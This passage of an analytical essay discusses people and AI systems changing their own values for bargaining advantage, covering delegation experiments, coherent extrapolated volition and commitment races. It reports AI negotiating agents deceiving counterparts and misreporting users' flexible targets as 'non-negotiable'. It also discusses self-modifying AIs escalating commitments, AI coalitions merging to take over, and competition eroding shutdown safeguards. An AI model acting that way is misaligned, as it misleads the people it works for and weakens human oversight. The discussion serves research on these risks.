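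This is better evidence for delegation than for the theory behind it, because the delegate in this experiment could not serve as a commitment. Perhaps adding a third person made the game feel more competitive. When responders had delegates and proposers could not observe the delegation, the responders got less, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. A person who appoints a stubborn representative therefore needs others to know that the representative is stubborn.

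Other experiments did not find that delegates make offers tougher. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (2015), Choy, Hamman and colleagues had proposers hire agents who competed for the work. Offers were significantly more generous when proposers had to use an agent. The researchers attribute the difference from earlier results partly to the contracts and partly to the responder's power to reject. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), the agents had no stake in the result. Proposers suggested giving away about half the money whether or not the agent had to follow their suggestion, and the researchers found no sign that having an agent made people more selfish.

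Tough instructions can also prevent agreement. The same article describes an earlier experiment by Schotter and colleagues, in which buyers and sellers negotiated either face to face or through agents. Talks failed 6 per cent of the time face to face and about 15 per cent of the time when buyers and sellers could instruct their agents only once. The main cause was the price limits that buyers and sellers set. Paying agents a commission rather than a fixed fee made little difference, partly because agents on a fixed fee were given tighter limits.

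People don't always choose the delegate that theory recommends. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) let the owners of two competing firms pay their managers a bonus for sales, which should make the managers more aggressive. Owners rarely did so, and they were right not to, because managers with different contracts did not behave as the theory predicts. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, tested a game in which each side does more when the other does more. The theory predicts that principals will reward their agents for cooperating, but the principals did not, possibly because the agents already cooperated more than expected.

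When a delegate decides for a whole group, people may choose someone generous. Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011) had groups elect one member to set everyone's contribution to a common fund. The groups mostly elected people who made everyone contribute fully, and replaced leaders who did not, though in some cases a bare majority exploited the rest.

### Instructing an AI agent to negotiate

An AI agent makes a convenient delegate because its user can ask for any degree of toughness. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition between AI negotiators. Dominant agents earned more when they reached a deal, but created less value for the two sides together. Dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes. The dominant agents may also have differed from the rest in other ways that explain part of these results.

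In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), researchers told some agents in a multiplayer game of conquest to propose deals that favoured themselves, even if the other players might refuse. These agents deceived other players significantly more often than agents without the instruction, although the researchers had asked only for bolder proposals. A user who tells an agent to bargain hard may therefore also make it more dishonest.

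Agents may take a harder line than their users asked for. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared negotiations with and without a user present, keeping the agent's private information the same. With a user present, agents opened 0.30 standard deviations more aggressively on average, though in one game they became less aggressive. They also held their positions for longer, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. One user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

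Presenting flexible wishes as fixed barely helped. Its correlation with getting a better result was only 0.08. The agents were also misreporting their users' values.

Facing a tough negotiator does seem to hurt. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as personal agents bargaining with institutions. The agents' scores fell by 7 points when the other side made very low offers and by 9 when it stonewalled. Two tough agents may fail to agree at all. In four sample negotiations from *AgreeMate* (2024), which used much weaker models, an aggressive buyer and seller reached a stalemate, while a passive pair agreed on 8 dollars.

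Tougher AI agents can get a larger share of a deal, but this advantage is uncertain, and toughness often reduces the total value the two sides create together. The clearest evidence that strict instructions cause talks to fail still comes from human agents.

### What a delegate cannot stand in for

A principal can usually replace her delegate, which protects her against a bad choice but also weakens the delegate's position. If town B knows that town A's residents would love a reservoir and can recall their reluctant delegate next month, it may prefer to wait. When a person has changed her own values instead, there is no principal the other side could appeal to.

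She may also misjudge her delegate. Harstad assumes that everyone can see exactly how much each delegate values the project. If they could not, town A might choose a man who seemed mildly reluctant but in fact strongly disliked the project. Under unanimity, if he disliked it by more than 60, his dislike would outweigh the other two delegates' support, and all three towns would lose the project. Someone who changes her own values can also overshoot, but a delegate's values may be wrong from the start without anyone noticing.

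The most important difference is that a person who appoints a representative keeps her own values. Town A's residents enjoy their reservoir as much as before, and the delegate's reluctance affects only the negotiation. Harstad also considers delegates with other duties, such as a minister who negotiates abroad and makes policy at home. A minister with a bias of *d* causes a domestic loss of *cd*²/2, where *c* increases with the number of domestic decisions he makes, so voters choose a minister closer to their own views. Someone who changes her own values will use the new ones in every later decision, so we would expect people to shift their own values less than they would shift their choice of representative.

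## What extrapolation does to values adopted for advantage

Suppose Carla has talked herself into wanting all of the café's profit reinvested, and her cousin has wanted the same thing all his life. A rule that uses actual values treats them alike, but one that uses extrapolated values might not. The cousin might keep his view on reflection, while Carla might drop hers if she thought for long enough about having adopted it to move an average.

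### From decisions to volitions

The best-known proposal for such a rule is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gave him box A would follow his decision, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

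In Fred's case, only one fact matters. For larger questions, the AI would estimate what people would want after four kinds of idealisation. One, "knew more", covers facts such as where the diamond is. Another, "thought faster", covers what people would work out with more time or ability. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method after thinking for another week.

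"Were more the people we wished we were" covers the parts of ourselves that we would change if we could. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and says that someone has to stop Steve from hurting people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. This idealisation probably threatens Carla's new view the most, because its result depends on why she holds that view and what she thinks of her own motives.

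The phrase "had grown up farther together" reflects how people's views develop through contact with others, so the AI should not work out what each person would become alone.

Yudkowsky also describes what he calls three ad hoc properties of an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

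### What the weighting rules would reward

In Yudkowsky's account, *coherence* is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little muddle or spread and no strong disagreement. It increases when more people agree, and when they support the wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. A strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if weights were added up, each person in the smaller group would need six times the weight of each person in the larger group to match it.

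Ruling out a narrow possibility takes less agreement than bringing one about, and distance, muddle and spread weaken support for an outcome faster than opposition to one. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. This may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

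Suppose an AI could end winter. Most people mildly like the idea, but Nils would miss the snow. Under these rules he could gain weight by coming to love snow more, since Yudkowsky mentions no normalisation that would cancel the change. He could also work out a philosophy of winter that he would stick to on reflection, and get rid of his fondness for mild evenings, which muddles his opposition. A supporter of the plan could make the same changes in reverse, but they would achieve less, because approving a plan takes more agreement than blocking it.

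She might instead learn to hate every alternative to her plan. If this only blocked the alternatives, it would be a mistake, because the AI leaves things as they are where people's wishes don't cohere. A veto suits people like Nils, who can live with the status quo. It helps someone who wants change only if others would make concessions to have it lifted, and the 2004 document doesn't describe any negotiation in which they could.

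Later in the same document, Yudkowsky stops treating CEV as a good world to live in and sees it instead as an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would prefer to it. He reclassifies the rules on coherence and influence as *auxiliary*, so the initial design need not include them. He worries that they would make the programmers' first solution too hard to replace. People who have to compromise about whether to abolish compromise will hardly ever abolish it, so he suggests that a strong enough win might rewrite the procedure outright.

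So Nils can't know which rule to prepare for. If the first decision is close to a majority vote, his cultivated passion for snow counts as one vote, however strong it is. But that decision could set the rules for all later ones, so any weight he gained would matter more.

### Later versions of the proposal

Yudkowsky restated the idea in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the reference site Arbital, where he called CEV too difficult to be the goal of anyone's first advanced AI. He kept the principle that a few people with a strong extrapolated preference may counterbalance many with a weak one. He also referred to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, in which each participant has limited influence and can use much of it on one decision. Under this model, a minority that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could expect to prevent it, since hardly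 anyone else would gain much from the cruelty.

With a limited budget, people gain no extra weight by caring more about everything, but they still gain it by caring about fewer things, as voters did under variance normalisation when they concentrated on the two options that could win.

The model has a flaw that makes extreme values far more rewarding. The delegates negotiate as though a lottery would pick the winning vote, although no lottery takes place. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise unless most of the others agree to vote for a lesser one. The others give in because even a small chance of the worst punishment is worse to them than the near certainty of the lesser one. Cederborg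 assumes that the AI extrapolates everyone perfectly, so better extrapolation would not help.

In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts the objection. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to the majority, a lottery that picks a dictator at random is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. This is slightly worse than a future worth nothing, so the 1 per cent can demand the entire future in exchange for not doing harm. Yudkowsky concludes that the negotiations must not start from such a lottery. Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore a preference about what happens to a person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it.

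Yudkowsky's note concerns people who hold such preferences genuinely, not as a negotiating tactic. Self-modification blurs this distinction, because someone who makes herself cruel to improve her bargaining position does so as a tactic but ends up with a genuine preference. If that preference survives extrapolation, her delegate can use it just as any other fanatic's delegate could.

The page does propose to delete some strategic thinking. The project's contributors would get a yes-or-no vote, through their extrapolated wishes, on the result for everyone. The AI would remove any worry an extrapolated person had about this vote, so that the vote couldn't influence what people turn out to want. That would remove calculations that arise during the extrapolation, but not a taste that a living person had cultivated for years beforehand. If the vote went against the result, the AI would try again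 without any part of people's decision-making that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. This might exclude the fanatics, whether or not they had chosen to become fanatical.

### The test for an adopted value

Let *E* be the extrapolation procedure. A person with original values *u* who adopts values *v* now gets

*u*(*f*(*E*(*v*), *E*(others))) − *c*(*v*).

If she had not changed her values, the rule would have used *E*(*u*). Her change therefore helps only if *E*(*v*) differs from *E*(*u*) and the difference moves the decision the way she intended.

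Suppose the café averages extrapolated ideals. Extrapolation leaves Anna at 0.2 and Ben at 0.5. It would have lowered Carla's original 0.9 to 0.8, because she slightly overestimates what reinvestment brings, but she makes herself want 1 instead of 0.9.

| What extrapolation does to Carla's new ideal of 1 | Her extrapolated ideal | Average |
|---|---|---|
| It removes the whole change | 0.8 | 0.5 |
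| It removes half the change | 0.9 | 0.533 |
| She regrets the manoeuvre and wants to make amends | 0.6 | 0.433 |

In the last row, she ends up with less reinvestment than if she had done nothing. This could never happen under a rule that uses her actual values.

So far *v* has stood only for what a person wants, but extrapolation also depends on her beliefs, her memories and her opinion of her own motives. Extrapolation can therefore treat Carla and her cousin differently. If *E* depended only on how people rank the outcomes, it would just be an extra step in the aggregation rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to the two steps together.

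It is also less clear which way Carla should push. If she trusts the extrapolation, she should want the decision to be close to 0.8, not 0.9. Both are well above the average of 0.5, so she is still tempted to exaggerate. But suppose the original Carla would have wanted only 0.3 after learning more. The average would then have been 0.333. If her adopted enthusiasm is still 0.9 after extrapolation, the average is 0.533, much further from the 0.3 she would have wanted. She can't rule this out, because she can't carry out the extrapolation herself. Yudkowsky calls it silly and dangerous to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, because doing so means resisting conclusions one would otherwise have reached.

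Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a reason to side with the original values. If a pill would make you think it right to murder children, you shouldn't conclude that the murders will be right once you have taken it, because the pill changes your opinion and not what is right. But this advice is for someone who hasn't taken the pill yet. An AI that extrapolates a person's values after she has taken it starts from her altered mind, unless it uses her values from an earlier date.

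Yudkowsky's definition of CEV also includes the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", under which the AI should take into account only those desires that a person would want it to take into account. It would check whether Fred wants a desire included before working out what kind of AI his volition favours. How extrapolation treats an adopted value therefore depends partly on how its holder would want it treated.

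### A value that lapses on reflection

Carla's belief that a decent business owner reinvests everything could lapse in this way, because remembering why she cultivated it gives her a reason to distrust it. Arbital describes a man who thinks he wants to ban green shoes out of kindness. When a printout of his emotions shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them, he changes his mind. If Carla reacts the same way, *E*(*v*) returns to *E*(*u*).

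The clause can support this result. If the AI asked Carla whether to count a belief she holds only for its effects, she might well say no.

She might also say yes. The man who learned to like opera to please his wife would not want that taste removed, and Carla may feel the same about a conviction that has become part of her life. More awkwardly, she might stop believing in total reinvestment but still want the AI to count the belief, because it serves the aim she had all along. She would not be lying, because she does want the AI to extrapolate her that way.

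The answer may depend on when the AI asks. Before the reflection, Carla wants the belief included because she thinks it is true. Afterwards, she may be ashamed of it or may see it as a useful tool. Yudkowsky does not fix the order of the steps, and he would let the procedure try a second order if the first produced no coherent result.

### A refusal to reconsider

Suppose Ann has come to insist on 0.6 of every cake, and part of her insistence is refusing to listen to arguments against it. Yudkowsky discusses a similar refusal by Fred, who won't consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong. Fred would still be indignant to find box A empty, so Yudkowsky counts his volition as muddled. Under the 2004 weighting rules, this muddle would reduce his influence.

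But the contradiction depends on Fred's indignation. If he would still be glad he had chosen the box after seeing that it was empty, he would be odd but not muddled. So someone who wanted a refusal to survive extrapolation would try to acquire one she would never regret.

*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes this kind of stability in self-modifying AI systems. AIs with different properties may each want to keep the one they have. A creed that condemns doubt could be similarly stable in a person. More time to think would not weaken it, because the believer would use the time to defend it.

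On a simple reading, the clause protects Ann, because she wishes not to be extrapolated beyond her demand. She could also appeal to Arbital's distinction between valid arguments and things that merely change people's minds, such as a pattern of spinning pixels that hacks the brain. Extrapolation should follow only arguments that are valid by standards the person would endorse. If Ann's standards treat every argument for a smaller slice as an attempt to hack her brain, extrapolation cannot use any of those arguments to reduce her demand.

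The clause can also be used against Ann's refusal, which is only one of her wishes. She may also want to be fair to Bob and to avoid being fooled, even by herself. If so, the AI has to decide which parts of her should control the others, a question Arbital leaves open. The refusal might also rest on a factual mistake, such as thinking that Bob has plenty of cake at home. Ann could then give it up as soon as she "knew more", provided the AI corrects her facts before it asks for her instructions.

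### A commitment that its maker wants honoured

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. *Parfit and the Russians* recounts his precautions. He signs a document that will automatically give the land away unless he revokes it with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he changes his mind. He tells her to regard a husband without these ideals as his "corrupted later self". Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells the rest of the story, in which he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document. She thinks the man she made the promise to no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it.

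People who adopt values as a commitment may want the same protection. Suppose the stranded traveller gets his lift by becoming someone who always pays his debts. If an AI extrapolates his values once he has reached the cash machine, his extrapolated self may conclude that paying no longer gains him anything and drop the commitment. A driver who expected this would not have stopped for him.

The traveller could defend his commitment by pointing out that, when he made it, he wished to be extrapolated in a way that kept it. A wiser version of him might agree, because people whose promises survive reflection are offered more lifts. Yudkowsky seems open to binding one's successors in this way. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition might produce a Bill of Rights that binds every later system even if people change their minds.

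But the "we" in the clause could equally mean the people whose volitions the AI is extrapolating now, and both the landowner and the man at the cash machine now want to be released. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He notes that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000, including changes that most people now regard as progress. The landowner may have grown greedy, or he may have learned something about farming that his younger self didn't know, and giving his younger self a veto would treat both changes as corruption.

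Carla could ask for her enthusiasm to be preserved in the same way, but on reflection she would have less reason to. The driver stopped because of the traveller's commitment, so the traveller owes him something, but Carla's partners never agreed to anything in return for her change of heart.

### How far to extrapolate

Extrapolating until every value adopted for advantage has lapsed can cause sincere convictions to lapse too. Suppose 1,000 people hold strong convictions, 100 of them adopted theirs for advantage, and each round of reflection removes half of the remaining strategic convictions and a tenth of the remaining sincere ones.

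| Rounds of reflection | Strategic convictions left | Sincere convictions left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 1 | 50 | 810 |
| 3 | 13 | 656 |
| 7 | 1 | 430 |

The first three rounds remove 87 strategic convictions and 244 sincere ones. The next four remove only 12 more strategic convictions but 226 more sincere ones. Reflection removes a much larger share of the strategic convictions in this example, but most of the convictions it removes are sincere because most people were sincere to begin with.

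Some of these losses are improvements. Fred loses nothing of value when he stops wanting box A. But a woman's devotion to her grandparents' language might fade after fifty imagined years among people who speak another, even though she was not wrong about anything. A refusal like Ann's could survive all seven rounds. Deeper extrapolation would then give people who want to tilt the decision a reason to adopt closed creeds instead of ordinary tastes, which they might at least have outgrown.

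How far Yudkowsky would extrapolate someone's values depends on who is doing the extrapolating. He thinks a friend should go no further than the other person would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. This limit would leave most adopted values in place, since Carla would not readily agree to drop hers. For CEV, he looks to medium distances and gives incomprehensibly distant selves mainly the power to object. He would accept a rule that extrapolates until people's medium-distance wishes cohere and don't conflict with those objections. That point may come before people have dropped the values they adopted for advantage.

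The further the AI extrapolates, the more the result depends on choices its programmers made at the start. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different reasonable definitions of volition may lead to different final procedures, each best by its own criterion, but he accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live. *On the limits of idealized values* is more critical, arguing that without strong empirical assumptions, an idealised self can't provide the privileged standard of value that many people hope for, partly because of circularity and indeterminacy. One reasonable procedure might keep Carla's belief while another removed it, and she couldn't ask her idealised self which was right, because each procedure would produce a different idealised self.

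If the design determines which values survive, people also have a reason to influence the designers instead of changing themselves. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the initial design. He also saw the temptation to change oneself, and writes that he would enjoy knowing that his personal choices counted, but not in any understandable way that would tempt him to manipulate his "extrapolated vote". Carla can hardly change her values to gain weight if she doesn't understand how the procedure would treat the change. But if outsiders don't understand the procedure, they can't check whether its designers have favoured their own values.

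## What happens when many people harden their values

Ann and Bob know exactly what they would gain by changing their values, though outsiders may not be able to tell how coherent extrapolated volition would treat such a change. When they choose among four options under range normalisation, each can expect 0.75 if neither changes. Either of them can *harden*, meaning become less open to compromise, by turning against the option that suits the other. If only one hardens, that person gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.6. If both harden, each gets 0.5.

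These payoffs make the choice a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each driver does best by driving straight while the other swerves, and worst if both drive straight. Swerving alone is disappointing but better than a crash. Going first is a great advantage in Chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where it achieves nothing because the other player does better to defect in any case. Once Bob sees that Ann has hardened her values, he does best to leave his own unchanged.

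### Demands that add up to too much

In a negotiation, the equivalent of the crash is a failure to agree. Suppose Ann will accept no less than 0.4 of a cake and Bob no less than 0.7, and each would really prefer no cake to a smaller share. Their demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both and they get nothing. If Bob had stopped at 0.6, they would have shared the whole cake. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) contrasts bargaining, where even slightly incompatible demands delay or prevent a deal, with firms that commit by building extra capacity, where payoffs usually change gradually.

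Firm demands do no harm if they are compatible. Ellingsen (1995), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, finds that when the size of the prize is certain, evolution favours people who accept half or more and reject anything less. Two such people always agree. In noisier conditions, more flexible people also tend to survive. Their flexibility encourages others to make greedy demands, so some negotiations fail.

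But people may disagree about what a fair share is. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two advanced AI systems that have each modified themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

The disagreement behind such a war could be small. When Ann was risk-averse, with a utility exponent of 0.5, and Bob was risk-neutral, Ann got 0.38 of the cake under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Bob got 0.67 under Nash's rule. If each insists on that share, their demands exceed the cake by only 0.05, but both get nothing.

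### Why bargainers take the risk

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the economist Vincent Crawford tried to explain why bargainers fail to agree. In his model, they decide whether to commit themselves before they know how hard it will be to back down. If one of them can back down easily, the other wins. If both find it too hard, they reach an impasse. Each may think the chance of winning is worth that risk.

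Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, study bargainers who can pay a small amount to try to bind themselves. They repeatedly rule out strategies that a rational player would never use, given the strategies that remain. If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes are left: one party gets everything, the other party gets everything, or there is a high probability of conflict. If an attempt works only with probability *q*, a single outcome is left, in which conflict occurs with probability *q*².

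When commitments are unreliable, both parties may have a reason to attempt them. Suppose Ann and Bob split a cake equally if neither has managed to commit, and that anyone uncommitted gives in to a committed opponent. If Bob is certain to bind himself to taking the whole cake, Ann gets nothing whatever she does, so she may as well save herself the effort of an attempt. But if his attempt works only 80 per cent of the time, an equally reliable attempt to bind herself to taking everything raises her expected share from 0.1 to 0.18, before subtracting the effort. Bob can reason in the same way. If both try, both succeed 64 per cent of the time, and then nobody gets any cake.

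People who try to change their own values are in a similar position, because the change might not work. But a lot depends on how much they could come to demand. Suppose the most that either Ann or Bob can come to insist on is 0.6. Whoever gives in still gets 0.4, so trying to harden is worthwhile only if the other's attempt has less than a one in five chance of working. A demand for everything is more dangerous because the other party gets nothing by giving in, and so loses nothing by hardening too.

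The damage also depends on how long the new values last. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model commitments that decay at random. The parties begin with incompatible positions and hold out until one commitment decays. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the final terms are.

Miettinen and Perea let all commitments lapse after each round of offers and make larger ones require a greater sacrifice. The parties then agree at once. The person making the offer doesn't need to commit, because she can offer the other party what he has committed to, as long as this leaves her no worse off than waiting for the next round. He knows this, so he commits to the most she will accept. He gets about 51 per cent of the cake and she gets 49 if each round of delay shrinks it by 5 per cent, commitments require almost no sacrifice, and many rounds are possible. An adopted value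 is unlikely to vanish after one round, so the models with lasting commitments are probably the better guide to self-modification.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo's wider concern is that agents will commit too early. He describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

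"First" here means that the other party sees the commitment before making their own. A driver who throws out her steering wheel at noon gains nothing if the other driver throws his out at one o'clock without having looked.

Ann and Bob's payoffs illustrate how such a race might go. Suppose each can harden at any time up to December. Going first is worth 0.9 in December and 0.05 less for each month earlier, because someone who hardens earlier understands less well what they are giving up. Going second is worth 0.6. If Ann plans to harden in December, Bob prefers November, and then Ann prefers October. They have no reason to go earlier than June, when going first is also worth 0.6. If neither hardened, each would get 0.75.

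Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is especially strong in *acausal bargaining*, where agents may never communicate but reason about what the others would do. An agent whose thoughts others can observe can't bluff, so it has to really commit, and quickly. An aggregation rule based on values read in secret would not start this kind of race.

One objection is that an advanced AI would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit while they are still learning, so they may not yet be wise enough to foresee the disaster. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that software could make drastic commitments just by altering its code, could more easily prove that it had done so, and might have less to fear from retaliation. By contrast, when a friend of his was a toddler and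 threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, they could safely refuse because she had no way to bind herself to the threat. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

Yudkowsky is more confident that a good solution exists. One approach he has suggested is to refuse unfair terms just often enough that the other side gains nothing by insisting on them. In the example where Ann and Bob's demands exceed the cake by 0.05, Ann could accept Bob's terms with probability 0.92. Bob could then expect 0.61, slightly less than the 0.62 he would get on her terms. They would lose the cake 8 per cent of the time instead of always.

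*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist the pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other party. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating to disaster.

Another idea is a compulsory waiting period. Nobody's commitment binds until the period ends, and each party can then confirm or withdraw it, depending on what the others do. The waiting period could lead to new races. It also works better for announcements than for changes of value, because someone who has come to want 0.7 of the cake may see no reason to withdraw.

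### Changing goals to join a coalition

People might also change their values to become easier to cooperate with. In the 2025 discussion that produced the cake example, one participant pointed out that agents with explicit utility functions may find it easy to merge, and that a coalition of merged agents might take over the world. Other agents, including humans and AI systems that share human values, would then have a reason to adopt explicit utility functions too, either to join the coalition or to defend themselves against it. The participant feared that they would do this before they fully understood what their utility functions should be.

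Suppose Lena can achieve 4 units of what she cares about on her own. A coalition offers her 10 units of a simplified goal if she adopts that goal today. She thinks the goal is equally likely to capture 70 per cent of what matters to her or only 20 per cent. Joining would give her 4.5 units on average, so she joins. If she had time to find out which figure was right, she would join only if it was 70 per cent, and would get 5.5 units on average. Because of the deadline, she gets one unit less on average, and she may never notice the loss, because afterwards she will judge the result by the simplified goal.

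Ngo first thought that AI systems with explicit utility functions would not be competitive enough for this to matter much. He then thought of companies, which have a nearly explicit goal of maximising shareholder value. This makes it easier for them to merge and raise money. Royal marriages helped to unite countries, as in Spain, because the royals' fairly simple interests stood in for everyone else's messy ones. If a small council came to decide the future of AI, a dictator could bring his country into the coalition in exchange for a seat, while a democracy might be deeply divided over giving its current leader so much power. Ngo concluded that merging depends most on whether others can understand an agent's goals.

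This broadens the worry, since agents of many types could simplify their goals. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a sceptic argues that AIs without explicit utility functions would be little better at merging than humans. Dai replies that there are ways to extend the argument for better merging to these AIs. For example, it might be possible to isolate the part of a neural network that encodes its goals. If only some networks allowed this, they might outcompete the rest. Competition could also put pressure on safeguards. An AI that lets people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that does not, and would then be at a disadvantage for as long as it kept the safeguard.

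Ngo still saw reasons for optimism. The universe is very big, so agents have much to gain from bargaining with each other. Few existing agents want much simpler goals, so most have a strong incentive to cooperate in limiting this competition. He also suggested a "generational contract", under which powerful agents would keep spending some of their resources on the values of their weaker predecessors, who would then have less reason to fight them.

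A common interest in avoiding a race may not be enough to prevent one, though, as Ann and Bob's case shows. Another participant was not persuaded by the size of the universe, because they valued resources mostly in proportion to the amount, so having plenty would not make them want more any less. But they doubted that anyone would need to simplify their goals. An AI could have the simple aim of keeping humans alive and giving them back the resources later, although what people would then do with the resources may be very complicated.

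### How much one person can change

Most of these examples involve only a few parties. When the outcome is the average of *n* people's ideals, someone who moves their ideal by *d* moves the outcome by *d*/*n*. Suppose a town of 10,000 people sets the share of its budget that goes to parks by averaging the residents' ideals, and each additional percentage point is worth 50 dollars a year to Omar, a resident. If he raises his ideal from 30 per cent to 80, the average rises by 0.005 percentage points, which is worth 25 cents a year to him.

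A smaller change would not help him much either. If the loss from living by adopted values grows with the square of the change, the most beneficial change shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Someone who would benefit most from moving 10 points in a group of three would benefit most from moving 0.003 points in Omar's town, so self-interest alone would hardly start a race to harden values there.

A movement can shift the average much more than one person can. If 3,000 residents each raise their ideal by 20 points, the average rises by 6 points. Each member contributes only 0.002 points of this, so she would gain almost as much if only the others changed. The movement's leaders therefore have to motivate members in some other way, perhaps through companionship or status, and they have good reason to try.

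Miettinen and Perea quote an example from Schelling in which union officials do something similar before wage talks. The union plans to insist on $2 and expects an offer of $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that management could pay $2, and perhaps even that negotiators who don't get close to that are incompetent. The negotiators can then tell management that they would lose their positions if they accepted less. The members really are determined, although the officials stirred up that determination to help the union bargain.

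If an opposing movement of 3,000 residents lowers its ideals by 20 points, the parks budget returns to its original level and the town is more divided than before. Under averaging, neither movement can prevent this by going first. The other always gains by pulling the average back, so their contest is more like a prisoner's dilemma than Chicken.

Where everyone has to agree, adding more people does not reduce what one person can gain by hardening her values. Suppose *n* risk-neutral people divide a cake by Nash's rule, and any of them can block an agreement. Each gets 1/*n* of the cake. If one of them comes to regard failing to agree as no worse than having 0.4 of the cake, she gets 0.4 plus an equal share of the remaining 0.6. The table compares her gain with the effect of moving one's ideal by 0.5 when ideals are averaged.

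| People | Movement of the average | Gain in share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.396 |

In a group of 100, a person who hardens her values raises her share of the cake from 0.01 to 0.406. The cake can meet the demands of two such people, but if a third hardens in the same way, their demands total about 1.2 cakes and nobody gets anything.

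In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg study groups whose members can declare before each round that they will reject any share below a certain level. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability. Under a unanimity rule, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and declarations are likely enough to bind. Under any majority or supermajority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out someone who demands too much. The towns did this with the reluctant delegate when two votes were enough to build the reservoir.

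Rules that add up unadjusted utilities offer only weak protection. Mira had to multiply her utilities by 41 to outweigh twenty people who each preferred the stove by 2 units. Against a million such people, she would need a multiplier of just over two million. No human could do this, but a program that can edit its own goals could. If two such programs disagree, whichever is losing can always multiply again, so they can keep escalating indefinitely unless the rule caps their weight.

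Omar's gain of 25 cents also depends on his thinking only of himself. Suppose he believes each additional point for parks is worth 50 dollars a year to every resident. His change of values is then worth 25 cents to each of 10,000 people, or 2,500 dollars in total. In a city of a million, each person would benefit a hundredth as much, but a hundred times as many people would benefit, so the total would be the same. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used similar reasoning in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) to explain why people who care about others bother to vote in large elections.

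Population size therefore does little to restrain people who want to benefit everyone and are confident they know how. A neighbour who is equally sure parks waste everyone's money has as much reason to harden in the opposite direction. Omar would have much less reason to harden if he trusted the other residents' judgement about parks, because the budget he wanted would then already be close to the average of their ideals.

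## Whether values adopted for advantage should count

Once Omar has made himself want 80 per cent of the town's budget spent on parks, his wish is sincere. A small parks budget will disappoint him as much as it disappoints someone who has loved parks since childhood. Game theory can be used to predict what will happen if the town counts his new wish or ignores it, but which choice is fair to Omar and his neighbours is a moral question.

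### Expensive tastes

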